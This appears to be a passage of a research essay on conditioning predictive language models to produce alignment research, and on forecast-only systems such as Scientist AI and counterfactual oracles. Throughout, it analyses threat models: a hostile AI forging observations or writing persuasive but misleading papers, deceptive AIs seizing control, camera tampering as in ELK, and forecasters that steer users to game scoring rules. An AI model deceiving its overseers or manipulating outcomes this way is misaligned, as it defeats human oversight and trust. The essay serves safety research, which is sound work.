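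If the wish comes true in only one in a million futures, the same judge keeps about 1,000 bad futures for every good one. Most of the futures it keeps would be good only if its error rate were below one in a million. Asking the judge twice helps only if its errors are independent, and a bad future that fools it once will probably fool it again.

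## Asking a predictive model for a finished solution to AI alignment

A finished solution to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, could easily be a one-in-a-million outcome. Hubinger and colleagues use it as their main example. They would have a predictive model write what human researchers would discover under good conditions, so that people could read the research without waiting for it. But the better the requested research is, the less likely the model is to predict a human author.

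### Cameras and observations

Hubinger and colleagues use "camera" for any process that turns the state of the world into data. A language model's camera is the chain from events, through what people write about them online, to the program that collects and filters the text for training. To predict what this camera will show next, a good model also has to represent things the camera doesn't show now, since any of them might affect what it shows later.

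A user can condition a predictive model only on what a camera would show. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of condition an observation conditional. They borrow an example from Paul Christiano and co-authors, in which a camera watches a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera, the picture may stay the same. The user can ask for a world where the camera shows a diamond, but cannot ask for one where the diamond is still there.

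A user can ask for a paper called "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", with good reviews and cryptographically signed endorsements from experts, but can't ask for the paper to be correct. A paper with that title might be a joke, so Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding that it did not appear on 1 April. Observations like this rule out jokes and fiction fairly well, but they are much less effective against an author who could forge the reviews along with the paper.

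What a model infers from an observation also depends on the information it already has. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a prompt stating that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he was going home to his family, while one with information that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake, which is hard to foresee even with detailed information about him. The same prompt can therefore lead a better model to infer a much stranger world.

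### Two answers from GPT-3.5

Hubinger and colleagues tried their example on versions of GPT-3.5, now several generations old. Given only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model generated the statement that "there is no single solution", followed by general advice. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the title, naming a well-known alignment research group, the model instead generated text presented as a full solution. The passage they print describes what the report will cover but doesn't include the solution. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether this was the model's best attempt at a solution or only a prediction of a paper that claims to have one.

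Another prompt, "The future of AI", produced a bland article about jobs and misuse that ended "This article was written by an AI writer." When Hubinger and colleagues asked for the author directly under the title, before any article text, the model produced "Sophia". They suggest that the model may have inferred an AI author from the style of its own text. They also give more ordinary explanations: fine-tuning may have trained the model to describe itself as an AI, or a credit at the end of an article may be more common when an AI wrote it. These were single samples, and they got different text when they repeated the test later.

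### Why a better answer suggests an AI author

The argument doesn't depend on those samples. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess would most probably have come from exceptional human players, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer. Hubinger and colleagues expect the same shift for other kinds of excellent work as AI improves, so a model asked for such work would become more likely to predict what an AI would produce.

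On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open problem about the limits of efficient computation since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) describes the proofs. If a model trained on text from these months is prompted with the title of a paper that settles a decades-old problem, it should give a high probability to an AI author, which a model trained on text from 2022 had little reason to do.

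An AI author may be perfectly honest, so the danger depends on what share of the candidates are hostile. Suppose an archive of papers on AI safety contains 900,000 by people, 100,000 by ordinary AI systems and 100 by a hostile AI that writes whatever will mislead its readers. All of the hostile papers look like full solutions, because looking right is easier than being right. The counts for each request might be:

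| Request | People | Ordinary AI | Hostile AI | Hostile share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any paper | 900,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 0.01% |
| A good paper | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.1% |
| An apparent breakthrough | 90 | 100 | 100 | 34% |
| An apparent full solution | 1 | 10 | 100 | 90% |

The hostile AI's share of the papers rises from the first row to the last because the request excludes nearly all papers by other authors, not because the AI writes more.

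The table also suggests that the autumn's mathematics could make hostile authorship less likely, even as it makes AI authorship more likely. If ordinary AI systems had written 900 of the apparent full solutions instead of ten, the hostile share would fall from 90% to 10%. When ordinary systems can do strong work, a strong result is weaker evidence of a hostile author. But this helps only if the ordinary systems are trustworthy. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this makes the method circular, because predicting a future full of AI systems is safe only if people have managed to align them.

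This can happen as long as the model assigns some probability to a hostile superintelligent AI existing, even if its training data contains nothing written by one. The model also doesn't need to be superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues argue by analogy that nobody should follow the advice of a human researcher who is trying to say exactly what a hostile superintelligence would say. That seems right, although a weak imitation would probably also contain mistakes that a careful reader could catch.

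### The floor

The archive fixed the number of hostile papers in advance. Hubinger and colleagues also consider a hostile AI that may already exist and can control everything the cameras show. Let m be the probability that the model gives to such an AI, and x the probability that the requested observation would occur without it. In the worst case, the AI knows what users will ask for and always produces it. Bayes' rule then gives

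P(hostile AI given observation) = m / (m + (1 − m) × x)

If m is one in a thousand, the results are:

| Probability of the observation without a hostile AI | Probability that a hostile AI produced it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 91% |

Once x falls below about m, the output is more likely to come from the hostile AI than from anyone else, so m is roughly the lowest probability a safe request can have. This is the improbability bound applied to a bad event that always produces the requested outcome.

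Both numbers are the model's estimates, and users may guess them badly. Hubinger and colleagues say that uncertainty about what other AI laboratories are doing could by itself make m quite high. They also warn that a model that understands international politics better than the user might assign a much lower probability to nuclear war, so a request that seemed to be above the floor could be below it.

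The floor would be lower if the hostile AI couldn't be sure what users would ask for. A comment on the post by james.lucassen and evhub suggests choosing a condition at random from a list of ten, so the AI would have only a one in ten chance of guessing it.

According to one reply, choosing the condition at random gains nothing. Suppose four helpful events are mutually exclusive and each has a natural probability of 1/8. If the user conditions on one at random, a hostile AI guesses which one with probability 1/4 and can bring it about, so the odds that a hostile AI exists double. If the user instead conditions on any one of the four happening, the natural probability is 1/2 and the AI can ensure it, so the odds also double. On this argument, choosing at random does no better than asking for the less demanding outcome. It remains open whether it could help in more complicated cases.

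A second lower limit on the risk is harder to reduce. The model may assign some probability to its training data coming from a simulation whose operators could change what happens next. Hubinger and colleagues call this anthropic capture. Any observation a user asks for could also occur in a simulation, so they expect the remedy to come from how developers train the model and inspect its workings, rather than from the prompt.

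### Worlds with less AI

A user can make a human author more likely by conditioning on a world where nobody could build an advanced AI. The condition might be a disaster that destroys chip factories, a steep rise in the cost of computing, or a nuclear war that some alignment researchers survive. The user chooses these events because they would give researchers time to work, not because the user wants them to happen.

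The condition must not be too rare. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a hostile AI will appear during the requested decade, and a one in a thousand chance that one already exists. Conditioning on a disaster with a natural probability of 1% might cut the first risk to 1%. But an existing AI could fake evidence of the disaster, so conditioning on it also raises the second risk to 9%. The total is about 10%, half of what it was. If the disaster's natural probability were 0.1%, the total would be about 50%, and asking for it would do more harm than good. These figures don't account for how unlikely the solution itself is.

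Asking only about the next year or two also leaves less time for someone to build a hostile AI, but it makes a full solution much less likely to have come from people.

### Predicting the past

The floor depends on the starting date of the prediction. A model trained only on old text should set m to the probability that a hostile AI existed when the text was written. If m is one in a million, an observation with a probability of 0.1% carries a risk of 0.1%, compared with 50% when m was one in a thousand.

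This remedy lowers the floor more directly than any other, but the model loses all later data, including most of what people have learned about the AI systems they now want to align. Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2023 that researchers could prepare large datasets for training future models before more AI-written text accumulated. A dataset started today would already contain much more of that text.

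A developer could instead train the model on all available data and then ask about a past that never happened, such as Hubinger and colleagues' example of a nuclear war in 2020. A model with data up to 2022 has plenty of evidence that there was no such war. It might still predict what would have followed, but it might also treat the prompt as fiction, or as evidence that something has tampered with the record.

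### Worlds with aligned AI

If the predicted author is an AI, the user can try to make it trustworthy. For example, the request could say that every major laboratory had adopted a safer method of building AI, with more outside testing and better coordination than in reality.

This approach requires some idea of what a safer method would be, and a developer who already had a good method could just use it. Adding news reports to the prompt that some unnamed technique had worked would help only if the model's predictions left open whether the technique could work. If they ruled it out, the reports would instead be evidence of a mistake or manipulation. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think the approach works better as a backstop, in case the model still predicts a world with AI when asked for one without it.

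### Many small requests

Requesting a solution in parts may be safer. Suppose a solution has ten independent parts, and researchers have a 50% chance of finishing each one in the time allowed. Their chance of finishing all ten is about 0.1%. If m is one in a thousand, an answer containing the whole solution has about a 50% chance of coming from a hostile AI. An answer containing one part has a 0.2% chance, so the chance that at least one of ten such answers comes from a hostile AI is about 2%.

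The risk might be lower still if the model is already nearly certain whether a hostile AI exists and only the users are unsure. The ten answers would then all be safe or all be unsafe, so making ten requests would be no riskier than making one. However, as james.lucassen and evhub point out, a hostile AI could hide its traces to keep the model uncertain, and the answers would then vary.

Splitting the work across prompts fails if each part depends on the one before. If a user asks for five years of research, puts it in a new prompt as if it existed today, and asks for five more, the new prompt implies that five years of research appeared overnight. That is much less likely than the same research appearing over five years, and the improbability builds up with each round. Splitting therefore suits a problem with many independent parts better than one that must be solved in sequence, and nobody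 knows which kind alignment is.

### Removing AI text from the data

A developer could also try to remove all AI-written text from the training data. The data would still describe AI systems but contain none of their output, and the model might learn that the process that collects its data leaves that output out.

The filter would have to be very good, because if some AI text gets through, training would no longer teach the model that its data never contains AI text. This standard was hard to meet in 2023 and is probably harder to meet now. Even a perfect filter wouldn't remove text that a hostile AI could persuade a person to write.

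### Asking for less

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest accepting the limit. A user can prepare a list of requests, each less likely than the one before, and measure how the quality of the answers changes. The user should stop once the answers stop improving, because a more ambitious request would raise the probability of a hostile author without improving the work. By this rule, asking for a full solution to alignment is a bad idea until the model can write one.

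The approach is also limited to work that some group of people could eventually produce, because asking for anything beyond that would almost certainly lead the model to predict an AI author. Hubinger and colleagues hope that work just within this limit, such as what a group of very capable people could do in about five years, would be enough to help align the next generation of models.

In mathematics, users now accept AI authors because they can check the results. About 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). If the code states the right theorem and passes, it hardly matters who wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues considered relying on machine-checkable proofs in 2023 but rejected the idea because people don't know how to state most of what they want from an AI in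 a form that a computer can verify. This is still a good objection for alignment, because nobody has a formal statement of "this system does what people intend" that could be proved.

### Jermyn's two proposals

Adam Jermyn's post *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022) describes a much more ambitious request, which it calls Patient Research. In the prompt's scenario, humanity bans research on more capable machine learning in the year 2000, restricts all chips with more than 10,000 transistors, and spends 2% of the world's income on alignment. The ban lasts until the year 4000, when researchers publish a textbook with proofs that its methods work, and others spend a century checking it. The model then has to write the textbook.

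The post assumes a model that predicts well under any condition. It suggests asking for several textbooks from slightly different histories and comparing them, which should catch honest mistakes but would be less useful against a hostile author who had anticipated the comparison.

This request combines several of the difficulties above. It describes a past that contradicts the model's training data, and a degree of cooperation that people have never achieved. A commenter feared that the most likely explanation would be a deceptive AI that had taken over and was "sending the world through a bunch of weird dances" so that someone would simulate it. Someone replied by asking why that was more likely than people simply doing something odd. A history as specific as 2,000 years of human restraint might well be less probable than a hostile AI that already exists, which partly answers the question.

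The other proposal is meant to expose a hostile author. The prompt introduces Alice, "the world's best alignment researcher", who could be helpful, overconfident or deceptive. Jermyn would first rule out overconfidence by adding that she has proved many difficult theorems. The prompt then describes an opportunity for a powerful AI to gain control in a way that would greatly harm people. Finally, the user asks the model what people in that world observe, and concludes that Alice was deceptive if she has seized control.

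Such a trap has to be believable. In the first version, humanity has promised to hand its weapons and factories to any AI that passes a test, which a clever Alice might find suspicious. In a later version, the leaders of one desperate country make the offer in return for help against an enemy. The last version specifies only that harmful opportunities exist and leaves the model to fill in the details. None of these would catch an Alice who steers people so gently that the change seems to be their own choice, which the post calls the core problem.

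### Simulation risk and running out of time

Any of these requests could return a hostile answer, but refusing to make them is also risky. In their post, james.lucassen and evhub weigh this simulation risk against the risk that someone builds a dangerous AI before people have solved alignment.

Suppose a plan has a probability c of producing a solution in the real world. A user can carry it out or ask the model for a world where it worked. If a genuine answer is enough for success and a hostile one means disaster, the request succeeds with probability

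(1 − m) × c / ((1 − m) × c + m)

With m at 1% and c at 10%, this is 91%, compared with 10% for carrying out the plan. The request is better whenever m is less than (1 − c) / (2 − c). This threshold is 47% for this plan and approaches 50% for plans that are very unlikely to work.

The advantage is so large because conditioning removes every world where the plan failed. Researchers in the predicted world also only have to write the solution down, which they could do even after a nuclear war that left them no way to use it. But the model returns only text from that world, so a plan whose value lies in a new law or a community of trained researchers is not worth simulating.

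The calculation is too optimistic because a user can condition on experts approving a solution, but not on the solution being correct. Suppose that without a hostile AI, researchers would publish a correct and approved solution 10% of the time, and an approved but mistaken one another 10% of the time. The request would then succeed only 48% of the time instead of 91%. The post treats this risk as small if good researchers approve the paper with high confidence, but that may be too optimistic for a problem nobody has solved before. The post is also pessimistic in counting every hostile answer as an immediate disaster, since a reader might notice the flaw.

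The same formula shows when to split a plan. Suppose m is 10%, and a plan has an easy step that works 90% of the time and a hard step that works 10% of the time. Asking the model for both steps together succeeds 45% of the time, asking only for the hard step and carrying out the easy one without the model succeeds 43% of the time, and carrying out both without the model succeeds 9% of the time. But if both steps are hard, with a 10% chance each, two separate requests both succeed 22% of the time, while one joint request succeeds only 8% of the time.

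How much risk to accept depends on how bad the alternative is. In the post's invented example, a solution will take 35 years on average and dangerous AI will arrive in 25, each with a standard deviation of five years. The difference has a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or 7.1 years, so the solution comes first only about 8% of the time. The table shows how much simulation risk it would be worth accepting to save each further decade:

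| Time saved so far | Solution comes first | Highest risk worth accepting for this decade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | |
| 10 years | 50% | 84% |
| 20 years | 92% | 46% |
| 30 years | 99.8% | 8% |

The first decade is worth an enormous risk because the people in the example are very likely to fail anyway. This reasoning could be dangerous in practice, because it justifies the biggest gambles for the most pessimistic developers. The post also sets an absolute limit, equal to the odds that a hostile AI already exists multiplied by the odds of success without the model. If m is 1% and the chance of success is 8%, a request with a probability below about one in 1,200 is never worth making. The post advises staying well away from that limit, because using it would require extraordinary confidence in the estimates.

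### Whether language models infer authors

A commenter on Jermyn's post doubted that a model would simulate anything. The AI system AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold. Similarly, a language model might write research without representing its author or the kind of world the author lived in.

If the commenter is right, the hostile author is much less of a worry, but the remedies would stop working too. They all assume that a sentence about destroyed chip factories changes which author the model predicts, and the danger comes from the same kind of inference.

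More recent evidence suggests that models do infer something about the author. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) collects results in which training a model on one narrow habit changes its apparent character. A model trained to write insecure code also starts to express a wish to harm people. This doesn't happen if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, presumably because following such a request reveals nothing bad about whoever wrote the code. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. Nobody had told the model a date, so it seems to have inferred one from the names.

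Measurements inside the networks fit this account. Marks and colleagues describe a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that researchers could strengthen or weaken to make the model behave worse or better. The pattern also appears when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters.

One experiment is more relevant to the worry about a hostile author. Researchers started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a private thought about not revealing its "secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that training gave the model this goal. Paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI takeover, so the model was probably imitating the deceptive AIs described in its training data. However, the researchers had supplied the idea of a secret goal. The experiment shows that a model can write as a hostile AI when the prompt implies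 one, but not whether it would infer a hostile author from a paper that was too good.

Hubinger and colleagues proposed more direct tests. Researchers could show a model an expert solution and an amateur one and ask which an AI wrote, or tell it that someone had built molecular machines and ask whether people or AIs were responsible. They could also give the model less and less likely conditions, from a fall in chip production to all AIs spontaneously melting, and see when its answers become strange. Marks and colleagues collect results about character traits, which don't measure this.

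Changing a model's training data can change which character it predicts. Marks and colleagues cite Tice and others (2026), who got a worse-behaved assistant by adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the data, and a better-behaved one by adding descriptions of well-behaved systems. If this carries over to predicted authors, developers could make hostile ones less likely without removing text about AI from the data.

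Present-day assistants also differ from the model Hubinger and colleagues had in mind, which would predict human researchers. They warned against asking it to continue text as an AI, but developers now train assistants to know that they are AIs. There is therefore no human author to keep predicting, and what matters is which kind of AI the training has selected. The RLHF conditioning hypothesis concerns whether the result is still a conditioned predictor. Anthropic says it is confident that predicted characters explain an important part of its assistants' behavior, but less sure that they explain all of it. It also worries that longer and more intensive training after the prediction stage could make models less like characters.

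Careful conditioning also has to compete with simpler methods. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 mathematics problems that month, mostly with a single prompt. If developers can get excellent work this way, few will want to invent a plausible history in which people did that work.

### The future or an imitation of it

A request for a paper from 2050 relies on the model predicting what will be written in 2050. The model might instead predict what someone today would publish under that date, which would usually be fiction.

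Hubinger and colleagues found some weak evidence of this in GPT-3.5. When they asked it to judge newspaper excerpts, it often called them inauthentic if they were dated after 2022, even when it had accepted the same text with an earlier date. The pattern was erratic, and the same article might fail with a date of 2050 but pass with one of 2100. The model also missed obvious clues, such as a July date on an article about snow in New York. The bird names suggest that later models can place an author in the past, but those models were trained on a great deal of nineteenth-century text and none from 2050.

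A present-day imitation of a future document would exclude the AI systems that may exist by 2050, but it creates other problems. The user can get only what someone could plausibly write now, and a full solution to alignment is even less likely today than in 2050, so the request is closer to the probability floor. Hubinger and colleagues mention a possible way out: the model might infer a present where alignment research had started earlier. That fairly ordinary explanation would limit how strange the predicted world became.

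Developers could train a model to predict the real future by giving it text in chronological order, so that it always has to predict later text from earlier text. They could also label each document with its date and web address, and then ask for a page from a trusted site in 2050. The labels are only observations, which someone could have faked, so Hubinger and colleagues advise developers never to include false labels in the training data. They don't take a position on whether predicting the future or an altered present would be safer.

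## A system that is asked only for forecasts

If a model can forecast the real future, its users may not need to specify a result. They could ask what will happen, or what will happen if they take a certain action, and then decide for themselves what to do. The most developed proposal for such a system is Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an AI that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals in it.

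### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues avoid giving AI systems goals because an agent with almost any goal has a reason to preserve itself and gain power, and because nobody knows how to specify a goal without loopholes. They expect imitation to be risky too, since a model that copies people may also copy their drive for self-preservation. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would instead estimate the probability that a statement is true or that an event will happen. It could help scientists, check the actions of other AI systems, and support research on safer ones.

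The nonprofit LawZero is developing a system called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) specifies the system's central part, the Predictor. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user enters "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the Predictor returns a probability of 0.05.

Two features of the Predictor's training are unusual. First, the developers rewrite most of the training text as records of who said what. "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain person wrote this on a certain date, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. Similarly, it is supposed to estimate whether a research paper's results are correct separately from whether reviewers praised them.

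Second, training is consequence-invariant, meaning no training signal depends on what happens after someone uses a prediction. The developers train on a fixed dataset and can't choose between two versions of the Predictor by checking which one's published forecasts came true.

A separate program, the Scaffold, decides what to release. It asks the Predictor how likely a specified harm is if it releases an answer and how likely the harm is if it doesn't. It withholds the answer if

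log(odds of harm if released) − log(odds of harm if withheld) > α

where α is a threshold that the developers choose. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and releasing the answer has a 30% chance of causing harm. If the chance would otherwise be 1%, the answer multiplies the odds of harm by 42, so the Scaffold would withhold it under any sensible threshold. But the rule measures relative risk. If α allows the odds to double, an answer that raises a risk from 50% to 60% passes, while one that raises it from one in a million to three in a million does not.

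The same check could apply to another system's actions. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor forecasts the consequences, while other controls verify the patch independently.

A public version would also refuse some outcome-conditioned requests. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues suggest blocking questions about how agents would behave. For example, an accurate prediction of what an expert chemist would do to make LSD in the user's position would give the user a plan for making it.

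### The probability of a dangerous Predictor

The 2026 paper's main theorem limits the probability that training produces a Predictor with a hidden harmful goal:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

When randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability that the trained Predictor is dangerous is at most one in a million. The improbability bound also multiplies a small starting probability by the largest factor by which selection can raise it.

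The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated false reassurances, and that C is small because training never rewards consequences. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured either number. The paper also lists requirements for rewriting the training text but gives no algorithm for doing it. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing power to train and evaluate the main components at scale.

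The theorem doesn't cover isolated mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents built on top of the Predictor. Even if the Predictor has no hidden goal, its forecasts can cause harm because people react to them.

### A forecast with two stable answers

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high forecast withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. If the newspaper publishes a probability p, the actual probability is

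f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

| Published forecast | Actual probability of a run |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 24.6% |
| 50% | 47.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 71.8% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 94.6% |

A forecast that remains accurate after publication is called a fixed point. This example has three, at 10%, 60% and 90%. Suppose the newspaper keeps revising its forecast to match the actual risk. A forecast of 50% falls to 47.6%, then to 44.6%, and eventually approaches 10%. A forecast of 70% rises to 71.8% and eventually approaches 90%. So 10% and 90% are stable, but 60% is unstable because any small departure from it grows. An honest forecaster could therefore announce either a 10% or a 90% risk for a bank with the same finances and be right.

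### Scoring the forecaster

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster its best average score when it reports the probability it believes, provided the forecast can't affect the outcome. One example is the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a run counts as 1 and no run as 0.

In the bank example, honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an average penalty of 0.09. Announcing that a run is certain has a penalty of 0.054, because a run then happens 94.6% of the time. A forecaster that minimised its penalty would therefore usually cause a run and still overstate the risk. Under the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, the best-scoring forecast is about 97%, which leads to an actual risk of about 94%.

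Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. For events with two outcomes, they construct scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as the designer likes, but these rules make accuracy at some probabilities exponentially more important than at others and still favour either the highest or the lowest fixed point. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average error was 0.10, measured as the straight-line distance between the forecast and the true probabilities.

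A developer can avoid rewarding influence by training the model to match past outcomes while treating them as fixed. The forecast then moves towards a fixed point, as in the newspaper's revisions, and its starting value determines whether it ends at 10% or 90%. But if the developer runs several forecasters and keeps the one with the best record, it could select one that causes bank runs. Consequence-invariant training rules out this kind of selection. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, notes that economic competition could also select for influence, and that a model trained only on historical data might still learn to influence outcomes once it can.

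In the 2026 design, the Predictor estimates what would follow from publishing each possible forecast, which gives a table like the one for the bank. The Scaffold then chooses among the fixed points by explicit rules that people can audit. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that this moves the choice from the Predictor to the Scaffold.

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing among fixed points by a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the forecast that "commits the least about the future". If that means the least certain forecast, the Scaffold would publish 60%, and a run would be six times as likely as if it had published 10%. If it instead picked the safest fixed point, it would publish 10%, but it would then be choosing a forecast for its effect on the world, as a planner does.

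### Forecasts that nobody reads

An older proposal avoids this choice by forecasting a world in which nobody sees the forecast. Stuart Armstrong and a co-author (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and assume that it seeks reward and could write an answer that persuades people to release it. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. The oracle writes an answer, and a random draw decides whether anyone will see it.
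2. Usually people do see it, but only after the oracle has shut down with a reward of zero.
3. Occasionally the program hides the answer, waits for the real outcome and scores the answer automatically.

The oracle gains nothing from a persuasive answer, because only hidden answers can earn a reward. The oracle's best answer is the expected outcome if nobody reads that answer. This assumes that the oracle can't manipulate the automatic scorer.

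The two researchers tested the idea with a small network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If a forecast was published, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the correct hidden forecast was 6, but publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. A published forecast of 10.5 would have been accurate, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed too low.

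This kind of error can be useful in a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people want forecasts of danger to be self-defeating. If an oracle describes the damage a flood would do if nobody were warned, people can evacuate, which makes the forecast wrong.

However, the method produces little training data. If the program hides one answer in 100, then 100 questions yield one training example, and someone still has to find out what happened. An oracle can learn whether a medical treatment works only if doctors test it even when the answer is hidden. Users also can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then forecast a world influenced by the second one's answer.

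*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* hides the answers only in an imagined world that the system uses for planning, so real answers don't have to be discarded. Bengio and colleagues similarly suggested in 2025 that Scientist AI could make forecasts for a world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. The forecaster then has to be right about a situation that never occurs, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring accurate answers to such questions is an open problem.

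### Forecasters that compete

A what-if forecast specifies how the user will act, so the forecast can't change the outcome by changing that action. But when a user compares several what-if forecasts, the forecaster can influence which action the user chooses. In a medical version of an example Hudson gives from Othman and Sandholm, treatment A cures 50% of patients, treatment B cures 25%, and a doctor uses whichever has the better forecast.

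If the forecaster is honest, the doctor uses A and the forecaster's average logarithmic score is −0.69. If it falsely reports that A cures only 20%, the doctor uses B and the score improves to −0.56, because B's results are easier to predict. Nobody tries A, so the false forecast never lowers the score. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this with a single forecaster if the user always takes the action that looks best.

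Hudson's solution uses at least two forecasters and gives each one its own score minus the average score of the others. Suppose both forecast that A cures 20% of patients. The doctor uses B, and both score zero. Now suppose one switches to the true figure. If the doctor goes by the more hopeful forecast for each treatment, the doctor uses A, and the forecaster that switched outscores the other by 0.22 on average. A forecaster gains nothing by steering the doctor towards predictable results, because that raises both forecasters' scores equally before the subtraction.

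Hudson proves that, among scoring rules that treat outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules like this one can work. In a toy simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained the ordinary way learned to steer the user, whose results soon stopped improving. The user's results kept improving with zero-sum training. The proofs assume that the forecasters have the same information and aim only to maximize their scores, so the method might fail if two forecasters shared a hidden goal.

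### Searching over what-if forecasts

Even if every forecast is honest, a program can turn forecasts into a plan by asking for one for each of 1,000 actions and carrying out the action with the best predicted outcome. Each halving of the number of candidates is one bit of selection, so picking one action from 1,000 takes about ten bits.

Hudson's method shortens this search to about ten comparisons for 1,000 actions. It splits the actions into two halves, compares forecasts of what would happen if the final choice came from each half, keeps the better half, and repeats until one action remains. Honest forecasts therefore make the surrounding program a more effective planner.

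Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful in a way that makes its forecast look better than any other. If the program draws its candidates at random from the actions that people ordinarily take, the risk grows with the number it compares:

| Forecasts compared | Selection | Chance of choosing a harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.01% |
| 10 | 3.3 bits | 0.1% |
| 100 | 6.6 bits | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10 bits | 9.5% |
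| 10,000 | 13.3 bits | 63% |

If the program instead considers every possible action, it always chooses a harmful one.

The improbability bound sets a ceiling of 10% for a search over 1,000 forecasts, and the same ceiling for conditioning on an outcome that happens once in 1,000 times. In this respect, ten bits of selection are about equally risky whether they come from conditioning or from a search over forecasts.

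The search also favors actions whose forecasts are too favorable, as selection on any proxy does. If all 1,000 actions were equally good and the forecasts had random errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the action with the best forecast would look about 16 points better than it really was.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) shows how an action could look better than it is. In its example, a SmartVault protects a diamond with many sensors and moving parts. A predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show. People rate these forecasts, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and a program searches for the action sequence with the highest predicted rating.

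Many of the sequences are too complicated to follow, so people can judge only the predicted video. The chosen sequence might keep thieves out, or it might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The forecast can be accurate in all of these cases, because the camera will show a diamond. Adding cameras makes tampering harder, but the search may still find a sequence that makes every camera show a diamond when the real one is gone.

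To forecast the video after tampering, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training a second output, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to know the answer.

Two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One reports what the predictor represents about the vault, while the other predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. They disagree only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, and then nobody can supply a correct answer to train on. The Alignment Research Center's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes checking whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason.

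Scientist AI is meant to estimate whether the diamond is in the vault separately from what the camera shows. It also has to express part of its reasoning as statements that people can inspect. This should help, but the 2026 paper acknowledges that the network might hold information that it never states.

### Forecasts of ruin and forecasts of safety

A forecast of ruin is stronger evidence than a forecast that all is well because, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, users can observe only what the cameras show. A thief who has stolen a diamond has good reason to show the camera a picture of it, but thieves rarely have reason to fake an empty pedestal. A hostile AI that controlled the cameras would usually prefer a reassuring picture too.

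Suppose 10% of plans end in disaster, half of those disasters look fine on camera, and 1% of good futures look like disasters. A forecast of disaster pictures then raises the probability of a real disaster from 10% to 85%, while a forecast of reassuring pictures lowers it only to 5%. Reassuring pictures are even weaker evidence of safety if a program chose the plan because the model forecast them.

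A forecast of a bank run might be accurate only because a newspaper published it, and a hostile system could falsely forecast a disaster if it benefited from the panic. But when a plan is still under review, a forecast of ruin is usually a good reason to reject it, while a forecast of safety is a weaker reason to approve it.

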